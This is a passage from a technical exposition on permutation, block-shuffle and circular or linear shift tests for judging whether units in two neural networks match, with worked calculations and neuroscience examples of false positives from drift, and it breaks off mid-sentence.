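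If each document is drawn independently from a mixture of one-tenth code and nine-tenths prose, the documents are exchangeable and the test is valid, but a low p-value may only mean that both units distinguish code from prose. Harris describes a similar problem in sessions from different animals, where activity and behaviour can correlate simply because the animals used different strategies and the recordings contained different numbers of neurons.

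### Exchange within a source

Exchanging code documents only with other code documents, and prose only with prose, discounts the difference between code and prose. For example, suppose two units' activations are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 1 on every token of code. If a tenth of the documents are code, the units' correlation is about 0.083. With 5 million tokens in 1,024-token documents, exchange over the whole collection gives replicate correlations that average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.0013, so the pair looks like an overwhelming match. When documents are exchanged only within code and within prose, the replicate correlations average 0.083, so the pair no longer looks like a match.

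| Documents exchanged | What the replicates keep | What a low p-value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Across the whole collection | Position | Any shared response to the text, including its source |
| Within a source, such as code | Position and source | Agreement on content beyond the source |
| Between chunks of the same book | Position, source, author and much of the topic | Agreement on particular passages or words |

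The last row assumes that the chunks within a book are exchangeable, which may fail if the subject drifts from chapter to chapter.

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes exchange within groups from exchange of whole groups and lets researchers combine the two. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends this to data with several levels of dependence, using only rearrangements that respect exchangeability. If a collection of books came from several sources, a researcher could exchange whole books, but only with others from the same source.

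Very small groups make the test too strict. On average, one document per group stays in place, so with groups of two, half of all documents keep their original pairing. The replicates then keep about half of any real correlation.

Some nuisances are properties of individual tokens, such as whether a token is punctuation, so researchers can't remove them by grouping documents. Ordinary session permutation can't test whether two series are related beyond the effect of a third. *Tests for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021) offers an approximate test for this. For each pair of sessions $i$ and $j$, it fits $Y_i$ linearly to the nuisance series of both sessions and subtracts the fit. It then compares how strongly the remainder correlates with $X_i$ and with $X_j$, and averages the difference over all pairs. The method assumes that the nuisance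 has a linear effect, so part of a non-linear response to punctuation could remain.

### Sentences as documents

The sentence shuffle that Zhou and Salhan propose is document exchange with documents of length one, because each feature has one activation per FLORES-200 sentence. The shuffle therefore has no position to preserve and no autocorrelation within rows, but sentences from the same article would still have to move together.

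They plan to match features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, instead of taking each feature's best match. Their alignment score is the average correlation of the assigned pairs. Like a best-match search, the algorithm has to run again on every shuffled copy. With 1,000 independent sentences and 16,384 unrelated features, a best match would typically have a correlation of about 0.12, and the one-to-one score would be somewhat lower.

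Another of their baselines matches a model to a copy of itself with its features reordered. The algorithm can always undo the reordering and give every feature a correlation of 1 with its own copy. This baseline therefore gives an upper limit for the alignment score and does not measure the score expected by chance.

### Shuffling shorter blocks

A researcher who has only one or a few long texts can cut them into shorter blocks and shuffle those. *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) describes the usual procedure for time series, which divides one series into contiguous blocks of equal size and shuffles the blocks while keeping the order within each. *Network Oscillations Drive Correlated Spiking of ON and OFF Ganglion Cells* (Margolis, Gartland and colleagues, 2014) used one-second blocks for nerve cells in the retina that fired about ten bursts per second. This kept the bursts but destroyed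 longer rhythms.

Blocks have to be long enough to contain most of the autocorrelation. Adolf, Weston and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging*, simulated brain scans with 420 time points and 500 locations, where successive scans had a correlation of 0.4. They measured how often a test at the 5 percent level found an effect in at least one location when no effect existed. The rate was 81 percent when they shuffled single scans, 11.3 percent with blocks of five, 7.1 percent with blocks of ten and 5.4 percent with blocks of twenty. They recommend at least 20 scans per block and at least four or five blocks.

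Blocks of ten scans remain common. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) and *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) both shuffle blocks of ten consecutive scans 5,000 times and call this the standard method. Ten scans may be enough for their data, but the right block length depends on the autocorrelation and doesn't carry over from scans to tokens.

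For activations, the variance formula gives the effect of the block length directly. Two tokens $k$ apart fall in the same block of $B$ tokens with probability $1 - k/B$, so shuffling blocks across the whole collection gives replicates with the bracket

$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{B-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{B}\right)\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)$$

The next table compares this with the true value for documents of 1,024 tokens. In the middle column, both units have autocorrelation $0.9^k$. In the last column, a tenth of each unit's variance is between documents, and there is no other dependence.

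| Block length | False positives at a nominal 5 percent, autocorrelation $0.9^k$ | The same, a tenth of the variance between documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (token shuffle) | 30 percent | 31 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | 6 percent | 27 percent |
| 100 | 5 percent | 24 percent |
| 512 | 5 percent | 11 percent |
| 1,024 (whole documents) | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Blocks of 50 to 100 tokens work well if the autocorrelation fades quickly, but they barely help with differences between documents. Even when the autocorrelation fades quickly, a search needs longer blocks than a single test does. At a threshold that replicates exceed once in 10,000 times, blocks of ten tokens produce about 22 times as many false positives as they should, and blocks of 50 produce about twice as many.

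Shorter blocks also split more bursts of activation. A cut falls inside a ten-token burst with probability $9/B$, so blocks of 50 tokens split 18 percent of such bursts, and blocks of 20 split 45 percent. The shuffle then separates the pieces, which can no longer produce one long overlap. Each new join also puts unrelated activations side by side. Adolf and colleagues vary where the cuts fall by moving a random number of scans from the start of the series to the end before each division. This increases the number of possible arrangements and prevents the blocks from lining up with a regular experimental schedule, but it doesn't reduce the number of cuts.

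Blocks taken from inside documents also lose their position. The start of one document can end up opposite the middle of another, so two first-token units would again be counted as a match. To prevent this, a researcher can exchange each block only with blocks from the same position in other documents, such as tokens 1 to 128 in each. This still cuts bursts that cross a block edge, whereas exchanging whole documents adds no cuts beyond those already in the real data.

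## Circular and linear shifts of activation sequences

A circular shift slides the second network's whole activation sequence along by some number of tokens and moves whatever falls off the end to the start. This makes only one break in the sequence, whereas shuffling blocks of a text makes one at the edge of every block. Each unit's activations keep almost all of their order, but they are now paired with the first network's activations on different tokens.

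### The circular shift test

Number the rows of both networks from 0 to $n-1$. Then:

1. Compute the best-match scores on the aligned data.
2. Choose an offset $d$ between 1 and $n-1$.
3. Replace row $i$ of the second network with row $(i-d) \bmod n$, using the same $d$ for every unit.
4. Compute the scores again, including the search for the maximum.
5. Repeat for every offset, or for a random sample of them, and calculate the p-value as in any permutation test.

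With four rows and an offset of 1, the order 0, 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 0, 1, 2.

Shifting all units by the same offset preserves the relations between them. Some studies deliberately break these relations. For example, *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* shifts brain regions relative to each other to disrupt their synchrony. In a best-match search, separate offsets would have the same drawback as a per-unit shuffle.

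Trying all $n-1$ non-zero offsets allows a p-value as low as $1/n$, while 1,000 random offsets allow nothing below 1/1,001. With 5 million tokens, $1/n$ is $2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is just low enough for a 5 percent significance level divided among the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium (about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ each). The smallest possible p-value is higher for short series. Adedayo (2026) had to give up a threshold of 0.001 in *fastC-GC and fastC-GC\**, which presents a method for finding causal links between time series, because many of the test series had fewer than 1,000 time points.

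Offsets close to zero leave the two networks almost aligned, so researchers often exclude a range of them, called a guard band. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading*, compared camera measurements of readers' eyes with the readers' brain activity. Each measurement covered 30 seconds and began 5 seconds after the last one, so neighbouring values shared most of their data. Ko and colleagues excluded every offset of less than 12 measurements in either direction, which left $n-23$ offsets. After controlling for lighting, head position and similar factors, they found a significant link with one brain rhythm in 28 of 48 people using an ordinary correlation test, and in 11 using the circular shift test. *Assessment of resampling methods for causality testing* instead sets the guard band as a proportion of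 the series length, drawing offsets between 5 and 95 percent of it.

For text, a guard band of a few tokens is often too short. In documents of 1,000 tokens, an offset of 100 leaves 90 percent of rows paired with another token from the same document, so two units that respond to the same topic stay correlated. A guard band as long as the longest document prevents such pairings.

The guard band has a price, since the remaining offsets no longer form a group. Suppose the complete test is valid and the guard band removes all non-zero offsets smaller than $g$ in either direction. At worst, every removed offset would have beaten the real score, so the false positive rate of a test at level $\alpha$ is at most

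$$\alpha + \frac{2(g-1)}{n}$$

With 5 million tokens and $g = 1{,}000$, the extra term is 0.0004. That hardly matters at the 5 percent level, but it is about 800 times the threshold needed for a search over GPT-2 medium. For the shortest series that Ko and colleagues tested, which had 110 measurements, the extra term is 0.2. These are upper limits, and the actual error may be much smaller.

### Evaluating every offset with a Fourier transform

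For two centred sequences, the correlation at offset $d$ is proportional to

$$c_d = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} x_t\, y_{(t-d) \bmod n}$$

The denominator of the correlation is the same for every offset, because a shift changes neither unit's values. Calculating each $c_d$ separately takes about $n^2$ multiplications. A Fourier transform avoids this by writing each sequence as a sum of waves. Shifting a sequence changes only the phases of its waves, so one multiplication per wave contains the information about all offsets:

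$$(c_0, \ldots, c_{n-1}) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\mathcal{F}(x) \odot \overline{\mathcal{F}(y)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. (Some conventions return the offsets in reverse order.) Adedayo proves that this gives the same values as trying every offset, in time proportional to $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$. For 5 million tokens, $n^2$ is $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ and $n \log_2 n$ is about $1.1 \times 10^8$. Computing all the offsets this way takes roughly as much arithmetic as computing a few dozen sampled offsets directly.

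A best-match search needs one forward transform for each unit and one inverse transform for each pair of units. At each offset, the program keeps the highest correlation found so far among the candidates. This is practical for a few hundred units of interest. But two copies of GPT-2 medium have nearly ten billion pairs between them, so sampling offsets may be more convenient for the full search.

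### What a shift preserves

A circular shift keeps each unit's values, so the unit is active as often as before. Its bursts stay whole, except for one that may be split where the sequence wraps around. In the earlier example of two unrelated features with ten bursts of ten tokens, the features overlap on five or more tokens at about 1.1 percent of offsets. This matches the true probability, which the token shuffle badly underestimated.

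A circular shift preserves autocorrelation almost completely. Ko and colleagues point out that it exactly preserves the circular autocorrelation, which treats the last value as a neighbour of the first. The ordinary autocorrelation changes slightly because the shift moves some pairs of tokens to opposite ends of the sequence. With 100,000 tokens and a lag of 50, at most 50 of the 99,950 pairs change.

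A circular shift destroys each unit's relation to position as well as the alignment between the networks. It also joins the end of the text to its beginning, which creates a transition that never occurred in the data.

### Why stationarity does not make the test exact

A permutation test requires that its rearrangements form a group and leave the joint distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. Circular shifts form a group, since a shift by 3 followed by a shift by 5 is a shift by 8. But Adedayo notes that stationarity is too weak to guarantee that they leave the joint distribution unchanged. In a stationary sequence, every unbroken stretch of a given length has the same distribution, but a circular shift joins the end of the sequence to its start, so the result is not an unbroken stretch.

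Suppose, for example, that a unit repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 forever, and we record its activations on six tokens from a random point in the pattern. The recording is stationary. Two independent units of this kind start at the same point a quarter of the time, and their correlation is then 1. Every non-zero circular shift disrupts the pattern where the sequence wraps around and lowers the correlation, so the p-value is 1/6. A valid test gives a p-value that low at most one-sixth of the time, but this one does so a quarter of the time.

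With eight tokens, the pattern fits exactly twice, so wrapping the end around to the start doesn't interrupt it. Two of the eight shifts, zero and four, therefore give a perfect correlation, and the p-value is 2/8. Unrelated units get this p-value a quarter of the time, as they should in a valid test.

Slow drift causes a similar problem because it makes the end of a sequence differ from its start. Joining the two in a circular shift then adds a sudden jump that the real data do not contain. Yuan and Shou found that circular shifts produced too many false positives even in some stationary simulated systems.

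### A guarantee when dependence fades

A break at one place in a long text should matter little if tokens far from it are nearly independent of each other. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*. They study shift tests like those astronomers use to check whether two detectors picked up the same gravitational wave. One of their results covers scores computed over two whole sequences, such as a correlation.

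Their test wraps both sequences around, starting the first at position $i$ and the second at position $j$, and compares the real score with the scores for all $n^2$ combinations. For a correlation, only the difference between $i$ and $j$ matters, so the p-value equals that of a complete circular shift test.

The theorem assumes that the two sequences are independent and that each is stationary. It then uses two quantities:

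- $\beta(\tau)$ measures how much one part of a sequence depends on another part when the two are separated by a gap of $\tau$ tokens. It is 0 if they are independent.
- $\gamma(\tau)$ is the most that the score can change if someone replaces $\tau$ consecutive values in each sequence.

To allow for the wrap, Liang and colleagues add a small margin $\varepsilon$ to every shifted score before comparing it with the real one. The resulting p-value $p^{+\varepsilon}$ satisfies

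$$P(p^{+\varepsilon} \le \alpha) \le \alpha + 2\beta_X(\tau) + 2\beta_Y(\tau)$$

for any gap $\tau$ with $4\gamma(\tau) \le \varepsilon$. The idea of the proof is to ignore $\tau$ tokens around the wrap. The remaining two pieces of the sequence are nearly independent, so putting them in the opposite order hardly changes their joint distribution. If the score is stable, the ignored tokens can't have changed it much either.

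Liang and colleagues tested the method on the daily share prices of Nvidia and AMD from 1999 to 2021. They paired 100 days of one stock with 100 days of the other from an independently chosen period, so no real link should exist, and used the correlation as the score. The false positive rate was far too high for prices, which drift for months, but about right for daily returns and volatility, which depend much less on the distant past. They used no margin $\varepsilon$ in this test, and adding one made no noticeable difference in their simulations.

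Suppose we apply the theorem to the average product of two units' standardised activations, which never exceed 5 in absolute value. Replacing 1,000 tokens in each sequence changes at most 2,000 products, each by at most 50. With 5 million tokens, $\gamma$ is therefore at most 0.02, and a margin of 0.08 is enough, which is small compared with a cutoff of 0.5.

The result is much weaker for a rare feature. If a feature is either on or off and is active on one token in 1,000, its standardised activation is about 32 when it is on. The same calculation then gives a margin of 3.2, which is more than the range of a correlation. The margin is this large because the theorem covers the worst case, in which both features are active on all the replaced tokens. Liang and colleagues suggest that a condition on typical data could replace this worst-case one, but they leave that question open, along with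 whether the guarantee still holds with a guard band.

Researchers have also used circular shifts as a null for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a score that can detect relationships a correlation misses. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) reports that an earlier shift test for this score had the correct false positive rate in large samples, but that nobody had proved it would detect every real relationship. The paper proposes the wild bootstrap, which uses random multipliers and has such a proof. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) adds that the shift can calibrate only tests of full independence, not tests of the narrower hypothesis that one variable leaves the average of another unchanged.

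### Harris's linear shift

A linear shift avoids the wrap altogether by giving up some data at the ends. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, takes two sequences of length $T$ and a largest shift $N$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Cut $N$ values from each end of the first sequence, which leaves a central segment of length $T - 2N$.
2. Compare this segment with the second sequence's segment at the same position. Call the score $V_0$.
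3. Slide the second segment by every amount $s$ from $-N$ to $N$, without changing its length, and compute each score $V_s$.
4. Count the shifts with a score at least as high as $V_0$, including the zero shift itself. Call the count $m$.
5. Reject independence at level $\alpha$ if $m \le \alpha(N+1)$.

Although there are $2N+1$ shifts, the rule $m \le \alpha(2N+1)$ would be too lenient. Suppose unrelated sequences give a score that peaks at every $(N+1)$th shift and is lower everywhere else. Each peak is then the highest score within $N$ steps on either side. The unshifted score is at a peak with probability $1/(N+1)$, nearly twice the expected $1/(2N+1)$.

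Harris proves that this is the worst that can happen. Call a shift a winner if its score is among the top $M$ within $N$ steps on either side. Suppose $M+1$ winners lay within $N+1$ consecutive shifts. The lowest of them would have $M$ other winners within $N$ steps, all scoring at least as high, so it couldn't be in the top $M$ itself. At most $M$ of any $N+1$ consecutive shifts can therefore be winners. If the second sequence is stationary and independent of the first, every shift is equally likely to be a winner, which gives

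$$P(m \le M) \le \frac{M}{N+1}$$

The proof requires only that one of the sequences be stationary, and dependence within the sequences can last any length of time. The score can be any comparison of two segments, and the sequences can take any kind of value. The guarantee therefore still holds when the second sequence is the activations of a whole network and the score is a best-match search.

Yuan and Shou independently discovered the same test. They point out that the more lenient rule can at most double the false positive rate, which is somewhat reassuring about studies that have used it. They also found that the strict test often detects fewer real relationships than other methods.

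The loss of data depends on the p-value required:

| Threshold for the p-value | Smallest $N$ | Tokens cut from the first network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 38 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 0.05 divided by 98,304 | 1,966,079 | 3,932,158 |

Harris used $N = 19$ in his example and kept 262 of the 300 time steps. For a single test on 5 million tokens, the loss is trivial, but correcting for multiple comparisons across all neurons in GPT-2 medium would discard almost four-fifths of the data.

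The size of $N$ also determines which relationships the test can find. Two units that respond to the same topic, but to different words within it, have nearly the same correlation at every shift from −19 to 19, so the unshifted score won't reliably rank first. With $N = 19$ the test will usually miss this relationship, although it can still find units that respond to the same words. With shifts much longer than a document, the test can find both kinds of relationship.

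The test can also miss a delayed relationship. For example, one network's unit might respond to a word immediately while its partner responds one token later. Yuan and Shou recommend moving one sequence by the expected delay before the test. Choosing the delay that gives the highest correlation in the same data would invalidate the result, so they either fix the delay in advance or test several and correct for the number tested.

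All segments need to be the same length. Ko and colleagues also tried deleting the wrapped part after each shift, which left fewer values at larger offsets. When they tested predictions of arousal, 13 of 48 people had a significant result with circular shifts, but only 3 did with this method. Correlations vary more when they are computed from shorter series, so the deletions may have made the null too wide.

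### A circular null for models of brain activity

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) made the closest use of shifts in comparing neural networks, in *The Platonic Brain*. They asked whether models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, become more alike as they improve. They ran 14 models from five families on recordings of six people watching ten episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*. To compare models from different families, they divided the recordings into 1,080 ten-second windows and averaged the activations over the six people.

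They measured similarity with mutual nearest neighbours and linear CKA and took the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Gröger and colleagues had done for vision and language. But they objected to permuting the windows independently, because brain activity changes smoothly and the baseline would be too low. They used circular shifts instead, applying the same offset to every layer of a model before taking the maximum. With only 1,080 windows they could try every offset, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/1,080.

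All 78 pairs of models from different families beat the circular null at the 5 percent level on mutual nearest neighbours, and 75 did so on CKA. Waehner and colleagues also scored each model on how well its activations predicted standard EEG measurements, such as the power in each frequency band. Within a family, models that scored higher tended to be more similar to models from other families on both measures. The number of parameters did not consistently predict a model's quality.

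These comparisons show that the similarity depends on the models receiving the same moment of the recording, but not what in the recording produces it. Waehner and colleagues removed no artefacts beyond those already removed from the dataset, so a shared response to blinks or muscle activity could also produce similarity above the null.

The null made the largest difference in the comparison between EEG models and image models. For the EEG family FEMBA and the image family DINOv2, the raw overlap of nearest neighbours rose with the size of the EEG model, but the circular baseline rose at a similar rate. All but one of the comparisons still scored above the null, though the excess did not consistently grow. When vision and language models were compared with functional MRI, a slower measure of brain activity, the scores also changed with model size, and the null scores changed closely with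 them.

Smooth representations can raise this baseline. If activations change slowly, the nearest neighbours of window 500 in both models are likely to include windows 499 and 501. After a shift, neighbouring rows are still neighbours, so the two lists continue to overlap even though they come from different moments. With the five nearest neighbours they used, an independent permutation would keep the baseline near $5/(n-1)$, or about 0.2 percent for FEMBA's 2,160 windows. Against that baseline, larger models would seem to converge simply because their activations were smoother.

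Language models could produce the same illusion, since autocorrelation in their activations grows with depth and tends to reach further back in larger models. Smoothness raises the average nearest-neighbour overlap between unrelated layers. For a single pair of unrelated units, it only widens the spread of the correlation, but searching for the best match turns this wider spread into higher scores.

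### Three ways to shift text

No published study of matched units in language models appears to use a shift null. A researcher applying one to text has to decide how the shift should treat document boundaries.

Suppose there are 5 million tokens in about 4,900 documents of 1,024 tokens each. Both networks process every document separately, and the researcher then stacks the activations in order. Three kinds of shift are possible:

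| Shift of the second network | What the replicates keep | What they lose | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each document, by the same offset | Document averages, most autocorrelation | Position, alignment of words | 0.001 |
| Across the whole stack, by any number of tokens | Most autocorrelation, order of the documents | Position, shared topics, shared document boundaries | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
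| Across the whole stack, by multiples of 1,024 | Autocorrelation within documents, position, order of the documents | Shared topics and words | 0.0002 |

Shifting within each document tests whether two units agree on anything beyond how active they are in each document. Two units that are active throughout French documents keep their full correlation in every replicate, so they don't count as a match. Shuffling tokens within documents is similar, but shifting also preserves bursts of activity. Each document has only one wrap point, which splits a ten-token burst less than 1 percent of the time. The researcher can also draw a separate offset for each document. The possible combinations of offsets still form a group, and there are so many that only the number of replicates limits how small the p-value can be.

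Shifting across the whole stack offers the most offsets, but the replicates vary too little if units' activations differ from document to document. In the real data, each document in one network is paired with exactly one document in the other. After a shift by 512 tokens, it is paired with half of one document and half of another. Two units that happen to have high activations in the same document no longer produce one large coincidence, because the two halves partly average out.

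If a share $f$ of each document is paired with one document and the rest with the next, the variance due to document averages is multiplied by $f^2 + (1-f)^2$. This factor averages two-thirds over all offsets. For two units with a tenth of their variance between documents and no other dependence, the true variance of a chance correlation is about 11.2 times the variance under a token shuffle. The variance under shifts is only about 7.8 times as large as under a token shuffle, on average. A shift test at the 5 percent level then has a false positive rate of about 8.5 percent, compared with 31 percent for the token shuffle. The shift test's relative error grows at the stricter thresholds that a search needs.

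Shifting by whole documents, a cyclic form of document exchange, solves this problem because each document is again paired with exactly one other document. If the documents are exchangeable, the test is exact, because these shifts form a subgroup of the permutations of the documents. Any non-zero shift gives every document a new partner, whereas a random exchange leaves one document with its original partner on average.

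The cyclic form also preserves some dependence between neighbouring documents. In the earlier example of books divided into 100 chunks, chance correlations between chunk averages had 9.9 times the variance that a random exchange gives. If the chunks of each book are stacked in order, shifts by whole chunks give about 6.9 times the random-exchange variance on average. The factor is below 9.9 because most of these shifts pair one book's chunks with chunks from two different books, just as a shift by single tokens splits documents. Shifting by multiples of 100 chunks would recover the full factor, but with only a hundredth as many offsets.

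### First tokens, padding and packed text

Position causes the most serious errors. The two noisy units that both jump by 100 at the first token of every 512-token sequence have a correlation of about 0.95. When the whole stack of sequences shifts by an arbitrary number of tokens, the jumps coincide only if the offset is a multiple of 512. The correlation is close to zero at all other offsets, so the p-value is at most about 0.002 and the pair wrongly counts as a match. Shifting within sequences has the same problem. Shifting the stack by multiples of 512 keeps the jumps aligned, so the replicates correctly have correlations of about 0.95.

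None of the guarantees for shifts covers this case. If every sequence starts at a known row, the activations are not stationary. Starting the recording at a random row would make them stationary, but the dependence between distant rows would never fade, because the position of one jump determines the positions of all the others. The two networks' activations also jump on the same rows, so they aren't independent.

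Dropping the first token removes the jump but not slower changes with position. For time series with a fixed trend, Yuan and Shou describe subtracting the trend, shifting the remainder, and adding the trend back in its original place. For activations, the trend would be each unit's average at each position. The replicates would then keep any agreement between those averages, although changes in variance with position would still move with the shift. This could be useful when shifting by whole sequences leaves too few offsets.

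Padding creates a false relationship in a similar way. Suppose a fifth of all rows are padding, on which two units, one from each network, are both zero. On real tokens, each unit has mean 1 and independent noise with standard deviation 1. The padding alone gives them a correlation of about 0.17. A shift across the stack moves one network's padding onto the other's real tokens, so the correlation in the replicates falls to about zero and the pair looks like a match.

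Deleting padding from both networks before the test solves this. Rows that were far apart may then become neighbours, as happened when Ko and colleagues removed incomplete measurements from their data. Ten of their 48 participants had gaps of up to 75 seconds, and the test shifted by rows instead of seconds. For text, deleting padding also leaves documents with unequal lengths, which rules out shifts by whole documents. Cutting all documents to the same length and discarding shorter ones avoids both problems.

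Packed sequences all have the same number of tokens, so packed text can be shifted by whole sequences even when documents vary in length. Such a shift preserves position in the sequence but not in the document. Two units that respond to the marker between documents will lose their agreement, since the markers fall at different places in different sequences. When a document runs over the end of a sequence, the shift keeps its two parts next to each other, except at the wrap, while shuffling the sequences at random would separate them.

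## False positives from shuffle and shift tests in neuroscience

The guarantees for shift tests depend on assumptions that real recordings rarely meet exactly. Neuroscientists have measured the effect of this by running the tests on pairs of signals that cannot be related, so any excess of significant results must be an error.

Statisticians have known of the danger since 1926, when Udny Yule coined "nonsense correlation". Harris recounts that Yule illustrated it with an apparent link between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Two quantities that change slowly often seem related because they have few chances to move in different directions during one period of observation.

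### Mice and cryptocurrency prices

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) is a deliberately absurd demonstration of false positives. Meijer correlated the firing rate of each of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice, minute by minute, with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time of recording. A standard test found a significant correlation with Bitcoin for 70.5 percent of the neurons and with Ethereum for 68.8 percent. When random numbers replaced the prices, the figure was 4.9 percent, as expected for a test at the 5 percent level. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, 34.7 percent of the neurons were still significantly correlated with Bitcoin.

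When Meijer shuffled the prices to build a null, 41.5 percent of neurons were significant. The drop from 70 percent may only reflect how Meijer counted. If the shuffle test counted correlations in one direction only, we would expect about 37 percent even with no improvement. Session permutation, which here compared each neuron with price histories from 1,000 other times, reduced the figure to 5.6 percent, and the linear shift reduced it to 4.2 percent. After a further correction for multiple testing, almost no neurons remained significant under either method.

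Slow trends caused most of the false positives. When Meijer filtered out price changes slower than about one cycle in three hours, the share of neurons with significant correlations fell sharply. Filtering out faster changes raised it slightly.

All the neurons in one session share the same stretch of price history, so the 40,010 tests involve at most 58 independent stretches. If the price rose steadily during one session, many upward-drifting neurons would pass together. A rate near 5 percent is therefore an average over sessions, and the rate in any one session can be much higher or lower. Studies that match language model units usually run every unit on the same text. If many slow units depend on the same few documents, far more than 5 percent of unrelated units in one study could pass even a valid test at the 5 percent level.

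### Neurons that seemed to encode value

The same error may have affected an established finding. Many neuroscientists believe that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode action-values, which are the rewards an animal expects from each available action. Earlier studies classified between 10 and 40 percent of striatal neurons as encoding action-values, depending on the significance threshold.

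Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the standard analysis on simulated data. A simulated learner chose repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward changed over four blocks of trials. Some simulated neurons encoded the value of one action. Others had firing rates that followed a random walk unrelated to the task. The analysis classified 42 percent of each group as action-value neurons. It should have classified slightly less than 10 percent of the random-walk neurons this way by chance, because it tests each neuron against two action values at the 5 percent level.

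Each neuron started at 2.5 spikes per second, and its rate drifted by only about 0.1 from one trial to the next. Over a session of 185 trials, drift of this size accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in spike counts, and random spiking accounts for the rest. The autocorrelation between neighbouring trials is therefore only about 0.1, but it lasts for much of the session. A language model unit with a tenth of its variance between documents has a similar autocorrelation profile, and a researcher who plotted its activations token by token might see only noise.

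Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then used a method that allows for drift to reanalyze real recordings in which earlier work had identified action-value neurons, and could not detect any. They conclude that the claim needs new experiments. They also describe a confound that correcting for drift would not remove. A neuron that encodes the probability of choosing an action can look like an action-value neuron, because that probability is correlated with the action's value.

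Some disputes over shuffling are about which hypothesis the shuffle tests, not its error rate. Brookshire (2022) argued that studies of rhythms in people's ability to detect a stimulus had extreme false positive rates because they shuffled data in time. *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, a reply, argues that this shuffle correctly tests whether there is any temporal structure after the event that resets the rhythm. Inferring a rhythm from that structure requires a further step. A token shuffle has a similar defence, since it tests whether the rows are exchangeable, but it does not test whether two units match.

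### Harris's simulated sessions

Harris compared ten approaches on the same simulated data. Each session had 10 neurons and 200 trials. A neuron's firing rate was the sum of gradual steps up or down at random times, two per session on average, plus slowly varying noise. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives a realistic example of such a step, an electrode that drifts and loses a neuron after 100 trials. If the experimental condition happens to change at about the same time, the neuron seems to encode the condition.

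Harris used linear regression to predict one of two behavioural variables from all ten neurons, and took the regression's error as the score. One variable switched between 0 and 1 in blocks of 50 to 70 trials, like an experimental condition. The other was continuous and drifted in the same way as the neurons, as an animal's running speed might. Harris ran 1,000 simulations for each variable, with and without a genuine relationship between the variable and the neurons. A standard test of the regression was significant every time, even when there was no relationship.

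| Method | False positives, block variable | False positives, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Linear shift, conservative rule | 2.7 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Linear shift, approximate rule | 4.2 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Cross-validation, random trials | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Cross-validation, contiguous trials | 54 percent | 92 percent |
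| Forecasting from earlier trials | 1 percent | 61 percent |

The cross-validation and forecasting rows use a looser criterion than the others. They count every simulation in which adding the neurons improved the prediction, however slightly, so 5 percent is not the right benchmark for these rows.

The conservative linear shift also detected all of the real relationships for the block variable and 89 percent for the continuous one. The approximate rule detected 91 percent for the continuous variable, so the conservative rule missed few extra relationships here. Harris also tried shifting the block variable, which is not stationary because every session starts in the same block. The proof does not cover this case, but the conservative test still erred in only 1.9 percent of runs.

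Like session permutation, the pseudosession method gave evenly spread p-values, and Harris considers it the most reliable method. It applies when the experimenter generated one of the variables at random. To build the null, researchers generate new histories of that variable by the same random rule, such as new sequences of blocks, and repeat the analysis on each one.

Circular shifts, phase randomisation and wavelet randomisation all did worse than the linear shift. Harris shows their p-values as histograms but does not give an error rate for each method. Harris reports false positive rates of up to 100 percent for circular shifts, phase randomisation, cross-validation and detrending as a group.

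### What drift does to circular shifts and phase randomisation

A simple calculation shows how a circular shift can fail completely. Suppose two unrelated signals both happen to rise in a straight line throughout the recording. Their correlation is 1. If a circular shift moves one of them by a fraction $s$ of its length, the signal climbs, drops suddenly where the end meets the start, and climbs again. The correlation becomes

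$$r(s) = 1 - 6s(1-s)$$

which is below 1 at every shift other than zero and reaches −0.5 at the halfway point. The real alignment therefore always ranks first. With 200 trials the p-value is 1/200, the lowest possible, although the signals have nothing in common. Harris gives the same explanation for the simulations: the jump at the wrap makes the shifted neurons worse at predicting behaviour.

A linear shift avoids this because every segment of a straight line is also a straight line. The correlation is 1 at every shift, so all the scores tie and the test doesn't reject the null.

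Phase randomisation takes a different route. It writes a signal as a sum of waves,

$$y_t = \bar{y} + \sum_k A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{n} + \varphi_k\right)$$

then keeps each amplitude $A_k$ and replaces each phase $\varphi_k$ with a random one. The result, called a surrogate, has the same power spectrum as the original and so the same circular autocorrelation. But every wave in the sum completes a whole number of cycles, so the surrogate's last value always lies close to its first. A signal that ended far from where it began can't produce a surrogate that does the same. The sharp jump between its end and its start also needs strong high-frequency waves, and random phases scatter these over the whole surrogate as extra roughness.

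For the two rising lines, the correlation between one line and a surrogate of the other is approximately

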